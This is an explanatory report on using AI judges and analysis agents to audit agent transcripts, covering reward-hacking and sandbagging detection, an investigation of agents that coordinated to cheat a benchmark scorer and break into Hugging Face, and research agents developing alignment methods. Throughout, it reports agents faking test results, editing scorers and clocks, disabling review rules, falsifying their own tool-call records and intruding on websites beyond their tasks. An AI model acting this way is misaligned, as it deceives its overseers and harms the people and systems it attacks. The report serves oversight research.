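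The wording of the question also affects the answer. Transluce warns that a language model asked to compare two transcripts will probably report a difference even if there is no valid one. It recommends measuring each transcript separately, for example by how long the agent explored the files before it started work, and comparing the numbers. Docent also hides a run's metadata, which can include its score, from the reading model unless the user chooses to show it. Hiding the score makes the model less likely to invent a reason for a run's failure.

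### Claims of work that never happened

Transluce's *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model* (April 2025) evaluated an OpenAI reasoning model before its release. Transcripts can expose untruthfulness such as claims to have done work that never happened. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to update a set of tests. The agent deleted one that it had failed to convert, then said that it had converted the tests.

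A keyword search would not be enough to find false claims about running tests, because an honest agent also writes "I ran the tests". The reader has to compare the claim with the rest of the transcript, where a real test run would appear as a tool call followed by its output. A language model can make that comparison across thousands of transcripts, and a person can then check the ones it flags.

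### Why a newer model scored lower

Transcripts can also explain a puzzling benchmark result. Terminal-Bench tests how well agents complete complex tasks by typing commands into a computer. On its official leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 36.9%, while the older GPT-5 Codex scored 43.4%. Transluce reran the benchmark, found a larger gap of 11.4 percentage points, and looked for the cause in the transcripts (*Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent*, 2026).

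The investigators paired each failed run by GPT-5 Codex or GPT-5.1 Codex with a successful run by the other model on the same task. A language model read more than 100 such pairs, wrote a short explanation of each failure, and then looked for patterns across tasks. GPT-5 Codex tended to make engineering errors, such as corrupting a file while writing to it. GPT-5.1 Codex more often ran out of time during slow operations such as training a model, installing large packages or cracking a password. The benchmark's instructions to the agents did not mention a time limit.

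Finally, the investigators tested this explanation with queries. GPT-5.1 Codex timed out in 49% of its runs, compared with 29% for GPT-5 Codex. On tasks where neither model timed out, GPT-5.1 Codex was ahead by 7 points. The whole investigation took less than an hour.

The time-out rates are the strongest part of the evidence because they come from a count and do not depend on a language model's interpretation. The reversal is harder to interpret because removing every task with a time-out also removes the tasks that need the most computation, and one model may handle those better than the other. The 7-point lead therefore does not establish that GPT-5.1 Codex would win if both models had unlimited time. Rerunning the benchmark with a longer limit would test that directly.

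### Testing the readers against human labels

In the Terminal-Bench case, a query could confirm the language model's suggestion. Often no such check is possible, and the only evidence that an agent cheated is a judge model's assessment of the transcript. To find out how reliable those assessments are, researchers need transcripts that people have already labelled. METR released such a collection, the *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors*, in October 2025. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks, and concentrates on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in a task or its scoring to get credit without doing the intended work.

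| Group of transcripts | Number | Where the behaviour came from |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 103 | Arose without prompting |
| Giving up with ample resources left | 32 | Arose without prompting |
| Sandbagging and similar behaviour | 1,505 | METR instructed the agent to do it |
| Benign, confirmed by a person | 1,014 | None found |
| Presumed benign, not reviewed | 8,229 | None found |

METR found the reward hacking by looking for suspiciously high or low scores, searching for words such as "exploit" and running automated classifiers. People then reviewed every case. METR estimates that 6% of the labels in the unreviewed group are wrong. If the mislabelled transcripts do contain misbehaviour, a perfect judge would seem to raise false alarms on 6% of the group. METR avoided this by testing judges only on the reviewed transcripts.

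Searches for natural sandbagging turned up no clear cases, so METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks without being caught. The agent often mentioned these instructions in its chain of thought, which would have made detection too easy, so another model edited the reasoning, changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". In the edited version, the agent still states its intention openly, which a capable agent that wanted to hide its ability might not do.

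The judge models read each transcript in pieces, with the first five messages repeated for context, and gave a score from 0 to 10. A cut-off on that score determines which transcripts the judge flags. METR estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of benign transcripts during an evaluation. At that rate, the best judges caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. Without access to the chain of thought, judges caught nearly as much reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the agent's code. They caught less sandbagging, because some of those agents revealed their intention only in their reasoning.

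Some of the misses were obvious to a person. One agent had to make a program run faster and changed the clock so that the scoring software would measure a thousandth of the real time. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with timers. Judges also rarely gave scores between 0 and 10. This leaves few useful cut-offs, so a group that can tolerate only a few false alarms may not find one that works.

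### A retest with newer models

A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with a prompt close to METR's. It used two of METR's original judges and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Claude models refused to label the logs. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

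Every judge caught a case in which OpenAI's o3, given the task of building a system to solve programming problems, edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. o3 had found that its code shared a software library with the grader, and it described the plan in its chain of thought.

Detection of reward hacking therefore seems to have improved since METR's test, but newer models may not be the reason. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary, attributes a 98% detection rate to GPT-5, which METR had already tested. If that is correct, different transcripts or a different set-up may explain part of the gain. METR's 87% is also based on only 103 examples, so it has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points.

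The rate for sandbagging has barely moved from METR's 78%. Better judges may not raise it much if the remaining transcripts contain little evidence of intent.

Hall and Thompson conclude that these judges are not yet suitable where a reviewer must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. A judge can be poor at identifying individual cases and still be good at counting them because of the arithmetic involved.

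### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 transcripts and 1% of them contain sandbagging. A judge catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good transcripts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags (14%) are right, because good transcripts outnumber bad ones 99 to 1. Kucharski points out in *Small hallucinations, big problems* that people will end up checking such false positives.

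The same judge looks far better on a labelled dataset. About 62% of the transcripts that METR's reviewers checked contained a labelled behaviour. At that proportion, and with the same error rates, 96% of the judge's flags would be correct. METR warns against using the frequency of its labels to estimate how often agents misbehave, because it searched for misbehaviour and prompted most of the cases itself.

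A judge whose flags are mostly wrong can still save a lot of reading. Someone who reads only the 575 flagged transcripts sees 80% of the bad cases while doing less than 6% of the reading. The judge would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8% for half its flags to be right, assuming it still caught 80% of the bad cases.

A second judge could also recheck the flags. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm the flags on 64 bad transcripts and about 25 good ones, so 72% of the remaining flags would be right. But two language models may wrongly flag the same passage, so the improvement would probably be smaller. The second check would also miss 16 of the 80 bad transcripts that the first judge flagged.

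### Estimating how common a behaviour is

The false alarms matter less to someone who wants only the overall rate, because they can be subtracted. Let π be the true share of bad transcripts, t the share of bad ones that the judge catches, and f its false-alarm rate. The share of all transcripts that the judge flags is then:

flagged = π × t + (1 − π) × f

Solving for π gives:

π = (flagged − f) / (t − f)

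In the example, the judge flags 5.75% of the transcripts, so the estimate is (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 1%, which is the true rate. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Nobody has to read the 575 flagged transcripts to calculate the rate, but the calculation does not identify which transcripts are bad.

The correction depends on knowing the error rates precisely. If researchers had measured the 5% false-alarm rate on 1,014 benign transcripts, the number METR's reviewers confirmed, random variation in that sample alone would put a margin of about 1.8 percentage points around the estimate of 1%. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to almost 3%. Collecting more unlabelled transcripts would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the labelled ones.

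The method works better for common behaviours. If 20% of transcripts were bad and the true false-alarm rate were 6%, a researcher who assumed a 5% rate would estimate that about 21% of transcripts were bad, which is close enough for most purposes. Hall and Thompson's favourable view of prevalence estimates is therefore more convincing for frequent misbehaviour than for the rare, serious kind.

### When error rates change

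A judge may also make more mistakes, or different ones, on new transcripts than on the labelled set. In each row below, 1% of the transcripts are bad, and the researcher assumes the original error rates of 80% and 5%.

| Actual share of bad transcripts caught | Actual false-alarm rate | Share flagged | Estimated share of bad transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 5.75% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 4% | 4.76% | −0.3% |
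| 80% | 6% | 6.74% | 2.3% |
| 60% | 5% | 5.55% | 0.7% |

A one-point rise in the false-alarm rate more than doubles the estimate, and a one-point fall makes it negative. A researcher can tell from a negative estimate that something is wrong, but an estimate of 2.3% looks plausible.

Error rates can shift by much more than this. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) discusses a review at Anthropic that used an AI judge on more than 140,000 transcripts, after Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Claude's reasoning described its environment as simulated, and the judge accepted this description. The judge flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it could read that reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the tool calls and their results. METR saw a similar weakness in the analysis agents it used at OpenAI.

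This seems to contradict METR's finding that reasoning helps a judge detect sandbagging, but the agents' reasoning differs in the two cases. A sandbagging agent in MALT often states its bad intention, which helps the judge, while an agent that sincerely misreads its situation gives the judge a convincing excuse. Running the judge both with and without the reasoning, and having a person review disagreements, would guard against missing a stated intention and against accepting such an excuse, at roughly twice the cost.

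Differences between datasets of real coding sessions can be hard to interpret. Zhang used a judge model on about 8,600 sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. The judge looked for agents that overstated their success and agents that weakened a check on their work without permission. In one severe case of the latter, an agent switched off the rule requiring a review, merged its code and then switched the rule back on.

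| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat | Transluce's sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening checks | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overstating success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

These figures are the shares of sessions that the judge classed as severe, and they don't include the correction above. Zhang instead tried to remove false alarms in advance. People checked severe cases in a random sample of 100 runs and rewrote the judge's instructions. A second model then generated arguments against each severe verdict and decided whether it should stand, and people reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the judge.

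The near-zero rates in Transluce's sessions suggest that this worked, because they mean the judge raised hardly any false alarms there. If false alarms were equally rare in SWE-chat, most of the 1.8% and 1.9% are real. But SWE-chat sessions may contain more situations that confuse a judge. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* also attributes almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks to a single user, possibly because that user's sessions had explicit rules for code review. Agents can evade review only where it is required, so the rate depends partly on how people set up their projects. The true rates could also be higher, because the judge had difficulty detecting lies of omission, which required checking the whole transcript for something missing.

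Human labels from the new dataset are the most reliable way to detect a shift. Checking the flagged transcripts shows directly how many flags are right, but measuring the misses takes far more work. In the example above, the 20 missed cases are scattered among 9,425 unflagged transcripts, and a person would have to read about 1,300 of those for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Human labels will not help if a transcript contains no sign of the behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether auditors could recognise models trained to sandbag by imitating weaker models. The imitations were so close that the models gave no obvious hints, and prompts designed to make them admit to sandbagging failed. If a judge flags these sandbagging transcripts no more often than honest ones, the share it flags does not show how common sandbagging is. Methods that read the model's activations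 were significantly more promising, but they require access to the model itself.

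## Investigating a real incident with AI analysts

In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research used AI transcript readers to investigate a real security incident, without any human labels to measure how often the readers were wrong. The incident happened in July while OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages and worked together to cheat the benchmark's automated scorer. About 700 of them later took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

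### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood originally planned to spend two days on site at OpenAI. OpenAI invited them back twice because the first sets of data left too much uncertain. They published their report on 26 August.

| Visit | Agent transcripts | Message-board entries | Limit on tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | 40 million |
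| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | 400 million |

They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI donated the API credits for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues value these credits at roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript.

The rate limit mattered because many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. If the average were 5 million, one pass through all 1,300 would take about 2 hours 40 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. The investigators made twelve such passes, which at the first limit would have taken most of a two-day visit.

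OpenAI's safeguards against hacking also hindered the investigation at first. The company then let the investigators use its GPT-5.6 Sol model without those safeguards, and they describe this access as crucial. A group with an ordinary API account might not get the same permission.

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it even for its own researchers. The investigators therefore could not rerun the scenario with one detail changed to see whether the agents would still attack. They relied on the reasoning in the transcripts to learn about the agents' motives.

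### How the analysis agents worked

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. An investigator gave a question to an analysis agent, which often managed a large tree of sub-agents. The agents returned a written analysis with a few passages for a person to read.

In each of the twelve passes, Sol looked for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans. It read every transcript in sections, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, sometimes sending a sub-agent to read a whole transcript, and reported how common the behaviour seemed.

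Most of the message board's 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. After the investigators grouped the fragments, they had about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages. The messages were in a dense shorthand that was hard to follow without context, so analysis agents searched the transcripts for the points where agents wrote and read each message. The reasoning around those points often explained what the message meant. For example, the investigators had assumed that "PHASEONE" was a stage of a shared project, but they learned from the added context that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had given hundreds of assignments to others.

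Tracing also showed how complete the data was. On the last visit, an analysis agent tried to find the source of 100 random messages. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that their transcripts came from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of that activity. The first estimate is slightly stronger than the sample justifies, because finding authors for 99 of 100 messages is compatible with a true share of about 94.5%. The agent could also have matched some messages to the wrong author.

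An earlier version of the test shows how much such a search can miss. The analysis agent searched the 285 transcripts then available and identified who wrote three of 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI searched the same transcripts in more detail and identified who wrote six. For the last visit, the investigators told the agent to keep trying different methods when a search failed.

The investigators checked the timing of events more thoroughly. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so they used moments when an agent happened to see a clock and estimated the times in between. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours out. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions,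 and the estimates matched them to within a few minutes.

The analysis agents removed one bottleneck by doing the reading, but they wrote well over a thousand pages, and three people still had to decide which pages to read and believe. For three of the twelve passes, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the output.

### What they found and how well they checked it

The main findings rest on very different amounts of checking.

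| Finding | Source | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files | Text patterns applied to the board's records | People sampled the results |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Sol's pass through all the transcripts | Spot checks |
| Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it | Labels from analysis agents | No careful inspection |
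| Agents knew that the attack was outside their task | Sol's reading of 10 to 30 transcripts | Quotations from several runs |
| At least 96 transcripts contain falsified tool calls | Sol's pass through all the transcripts | Investigators found cases it had missed |
| Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did | Sol's pass through all the transcripts | Some of its ten hits were false alarms |

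The size of the message board is the best-supported of these results because it comes from counting records. The finding that the agents knew they were breaking the rules is also well supported, though the sample was small. One agent wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so it should continue. A few agents held back, though this rarely changed what the agents did. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering.

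The figures for motive are much less certain. The labels overlapped, and 89 of the 100 agents also seemed to be looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. When an analysis agent had to choose one main motive for each, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues believe these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

Many agents also worked to help the group. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of completing their task, because the results might help others to cheat. The transcripts contain many statements describing this behaviour, so there is little doubt that it happened. It is less clear how much it helped, and the investigators say some of the coordination may have distracted agents from their goal.

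The falsified tool calls affect the evidence for everything else, because an AI analyst could be reading a record that its subject had altered. Some agents had found a way to run one command while their transcript showed another. They did this because they believed the scorer would check the transcript for cheating, though OpenAI had set up no such check. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They argue that agents capable of more serious tampering would probably have left some intermediate attempts behind, but accept that successful tampering might leave no trace.

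Sol's first search for deception missed these tool calls. The investigators came across them in follow-up work, then wrote a new search for tampering. The wording of a search also greatly affected the numbers. By a strict reading, at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier, looser searches that included some other forms of cheating gave about 50%.

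### Why the analysis agents were hard to trust

Some errors went unnoticed for a long time. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure. Another invented several differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent asked to find anything interesting made many claims that did not hold up, though it also found some real conflicts between agents. The investigators expect that other errors remain in their report, because they could not check everything and the agents' explanations were often hard to understand.

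METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which Wijk and colleagues cite, had already found that agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. In August, better prompts helped somewhat, but the investigators still thought that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes. The August report also identifies an error that consistently went in one direction, so extra samples from the same model would not average it out.

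Sol often took the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote up the case did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review it, the second agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. It reasoned that the attacker had approval from the other agents on the message board, and perhaps from the project's owner.

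The second opinion made the account worse because both analysts had the same bias. The excuse came from the subject's own reasoning, as it did when an AI judge accepted Claude's claim that a real system was simulated.

This bias weakens some findings more than others. If an analyst that tends to excuse agents still concludes that they knew they were doing wrong, that conclusion is probably right. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is less reliable, because an analyst that treats a deceptive description as innocent will undercount deception. Wijk and colleagues also worry that Sol exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, which could affect the most striking stories in the report.

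The investigators had no protection against an analyst that deliberately misled them. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself powered about 5% of the attacking agents, which cooperated in activity they knew was unwanted. Reading about that cooperation might have made an analysis agent more likely to side with the attackers. The investigators noticed no lies, but were not confident they would have detected one. One of them added, in a thread archived by The Code, that the team had no strong reason to expect deliberate sabotage.

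As with the AI checkers described earlier, investigators could reduce the risk by adding a model from another company or by planting transcripts that contain known misconduct. But a deceptive analyst might recognise these transcripts and report only those.

Wijk and colleagues reply that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. At an average of 5 million tokens per transcript, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 160 years to read every transcript once. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, calls this dependence on AI a paradox. But the need for AI readers does not explain why three people had only six days to check the agents' work. With more staff or a later deadline, people could have examined far more of the results while the same agents did the reading.

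### What OpenAI let them examine and publish

The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. The agreement did not include three topics from METR's earlier published description of what such an investigation could cover: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

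OpenAI also set the investigation's dates, from 26 June to 13 July. The period starts when a model first gained administrator access to an internal software store and ends with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's account agrees with the end date. But agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so the investigators could see the attack but very little of how the agents' unauthorised behaviour began.

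The dates also excluded most of a separate incident. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, agents began posting on a dormant German wiki on 24 May and made about 13,000 edits in the week after 16 June. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also withheld some numbers and details of how it had trained the main model, and commented on several drafts. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the text mentions.

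Some commentators objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and that a report the company can edit is not independent. They also argued that METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next incident. This last objection is hard to dismiss, because the investigators partly concede it. Wijk and colleagues say they were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

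The published findings are still damaging to OpenAI, which suggests that its power to edit did not suppress the main story. In early August the company chose to continue with the existing data because assembling the broader sets the investigators proposed would have taken substantial extra time, but it eventually supplied a nearly complete set of transcripts. thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found the outside report far more revealing than the one OpenAI published the same day. The limits on scope did more harm than the redactions, because the investigators could mark a deleted passage but could not report on events for which they had no data.

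### Looking for traces in public records

Outsiders can also investigate without a company's help. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers searched for more sites like the German wiki. One of them, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, had an AI agent search the web for traces of the same group. The volunteers found likely activity on at least 14 sites.

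Transluce published two larger inquiries in September. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) studied about 30,000 records from a security service that scans web addresses submitted by its users. Agents had apparently used the service to reach pages they could not open directly, and each public scan left a record. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) added data from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese archive that saves web pages on request.

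These records list which addresses were requested and when, but not the model's name or chain of thought, so the researchers had to infer the rest. On 6 March, for example, someone tried to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics and switched to a more elaborate method each time the last one failed. The same technique appeared in thousands of requests from mid-April, many of them for data that the wiki agents were also looking for. These requests dropped off on the same day as the activity on the wiki. Each of these facts could be a coincidence, but together they are good evidence that the requests were connected to the wiki agents.

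Most of the requests were attempts to look up ordinary facts. In five cases, the requests included attempts to break into the site that held the data.

| Target | Date in 2026 | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | 25–26 May | No direct link |
| Data USA, a public statistics site | 28 May | Same targets, tactics and timing as the wiki agents |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Similar tactics and dates, but no confident attribution |
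| US Department of Education | 17 June | Tags beginning with "oai" |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Same targets, tactics and timing as the wiki agents |

The evidence is most detailed for the Department of Education case. Agents sent more than 200,000 requests for school statistics through Arquivo.pt. The codes in the requests stood for a particular school year, a measure of race-related bullying and four states. All of these appear in one question from DeepSearchQA, a public Google benchmark that tests how well agents find obscure facts. More than 10,000 requests also carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those used the codes needed for that question.

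The match makes it very likely that the agents were working on the benchmark question, and therefore that nobody had asked them to hack anything. It is weaker evidence of who ran them, because any developer can use a public benchmark. The tag suggests that OpenAI ran them, but the sender of a request can write any tag. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged unexpected activity by its agents on several US government sites. This makes it more plausible that the agents were OpenAI's, but does not confirm that they sent each request.

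Public records can also understate what happened. Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any break-in attempts in their first dataset had succeeded, but warned that agents might have used private scans or other routes. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites. The announcement probably covered the activity that Transluce found. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an agent gained unauthorised access to non-public government information. The archive preserved some of the attempts, but not the successful intrusion.

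The evidence also gets weaker further back in time. Records from November 2025 contain bursts of requests for theme-park statistics and Thai government data, which later agents also sought. These requests were simpler than the later ones, and Cable and colleagues are less sure that the same agents made them. The researchers suggest that agents may have learned to get around restrictions over several rounds of training. The dates fit that explanation, but they also fit a series of unrelated models with different abilities. OpenAI's training records could show which explanation is right, but METR and Redwood did not have permission to investigate that question.

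Similar tactics are not enough to identify a company. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page lists an October finding by a volunteer that models from MiniMax, Z.ai and xAI also tried to get past website restrictions during public benchmark tests, though they are not confirmed to have succeeded. The Canadian requests could therefore have come from another developer's agents. Two other volunteer posts from the same month, about an old jazz recording and searches of historical newspapers, list both the model and its operator as unknown.

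## Agents that propose and test alignment methods

The agents described so far study models but do not improve them. Some researchers have also begun to use agents to develop methods for training alignment failures out of models. An agent proposes a method, tries it on a small model, checks the score and tries again. The most detailed test of this approach is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner published in August 2026.

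### How the research loop works

Each run deals with one alignment failure. Four agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 first survey the literature and describe each method they find in enough detail for another agent to reproduce it. Five research agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then work in parallel until their scores stop improving, or for at most 48 hours.

In each round, a research agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, compares a few methods and chooses one to write up as a short paper. It then has about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip to train the subject model. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the agent posts the result to a forum that all five agents share. The agent starts the next round in a new session, with only a file of notes on what it has already tried.

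The agent has to finish its paper before training begins, so it cannot change the rationale to suit the result. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checks that the code matches the paper and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or takes its training data from Claude or another larger model. Without that last rule, an agent could train the small model to imitate Claude, which would not help anyone trying to align a model stronger than Claude.

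For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates how far the method has moved the model towards a perfect score:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents try to maximise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks, so an agent gains little by neglecting one of them. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of only about 20%. The evaluator also disqualifies methods that make the model clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

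The agents knew which benchmarks counted towards their score but never saw the questions. For each failure, the researchers kept one more benchmark entirely hidden from the agents.

| Failure | Behaviour to remove | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandoning the truth to agree with the user | Repeated pushback over a false assumption |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | An unfamiliar type of disguise |
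| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data or tool results | Agents that use tools |
| Power seeking | Gaining advantages by covert or harmful means | Other games from the same collection |
| Deception | Saying something it knows to be false when under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source does not support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | Scenes with new occupations |
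| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | Cases under EU data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for what the user wants | Text games that pit reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

### Gains on new tests

The subject models were open-weight and had between 2 and 7 billion parameters. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. For each of the ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks test generalisation harder than others. The power-seeking benchmark stays within the same collection of games, while the prompt-injection benchmark moves to agents that use tools.

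The trained models also behaved better in Petri audits on almost every failure. These audits are a cleaner test than the hidden benchmarks, because the researchers used the benchmark results, not the audit results, to choose which method to take forward. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and judged the audits. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised against a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise.

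The winning method for reducing deception targeted a failure in the subject model, Gemma-2-2B, which often states a fact correctly and then denies it under pressure. The agent trained the model to give its own honest answer with or without pressure. The agent also wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a false statement and the other a true one. The model had to correct the false statement and accept the true one, so it could not succeed by contradicting everything.

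The winning methods probably also made the models somewhat less useful. The evaluator disqualified a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the interval for the original's, which takes a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. The winning methods lowered the score for following instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but ten drops out of ten would happen only about once in 1,000 times if rises and falls were equally likely and the cases were independent. Some cases share a subject model, so the real probability is higher.

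After the runs, an Opus 4.8 monitor found that the agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a winning method. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where they tended to state what they were doing, so it might miss an agent that cheated without saying so.

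### Agents compared with human researchers

The study recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best agent method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents took the lead after 6.4 hours on average.

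Anthropic's summary gives deception as an example, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. The human figure is an average over six proposals that nobody could revise, while the agents' figure is the best of more than 150 attempts in one run. The same summary reports that the best agent method did 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead. Picking the best of so many attempts also inflates its score. If 150 methods were equally good, random variation alone would put the top score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

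The best human idea against deception used the same basic mechanism as the agents' best method: both trained the model to match its own honest answers. This suggests that the agents' advantage came largely from being able to test and refine their ideas. The researchers accept that this was not a direct comparison, and a fairer one would let people see their scores and try again.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in API use, while the study paid people $150 an hour. But five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960 before GPU costs, not far below the $1,200 for a person who took the full eight hours. The agents would produce a long series of tested ideas in that time, while the person would produce one untested idea.

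The researchers also started each of 30 new runs with a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. The agents may not have needed human ideas, but people had already chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the rules.

### Anthropic's part in the work

This research was not independent in the sense used here. Chen was affiliated with both the Anthropic Fellows Program and Anthropic, Kirchner worked at Anthropic, and Wen was at the University of California, Berkeley. Anthropic's models also surveyed the literature, did the research and checked it for cheating.

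One of the experiments would have been impossible without Anthropic, because it used an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix this model. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. But the 65% was measured with the same kind of Petri audit that Sonnet 5 was optimising for, and the audit covered only the ten failures, whereas Anthropic's full training has to deal with many more.

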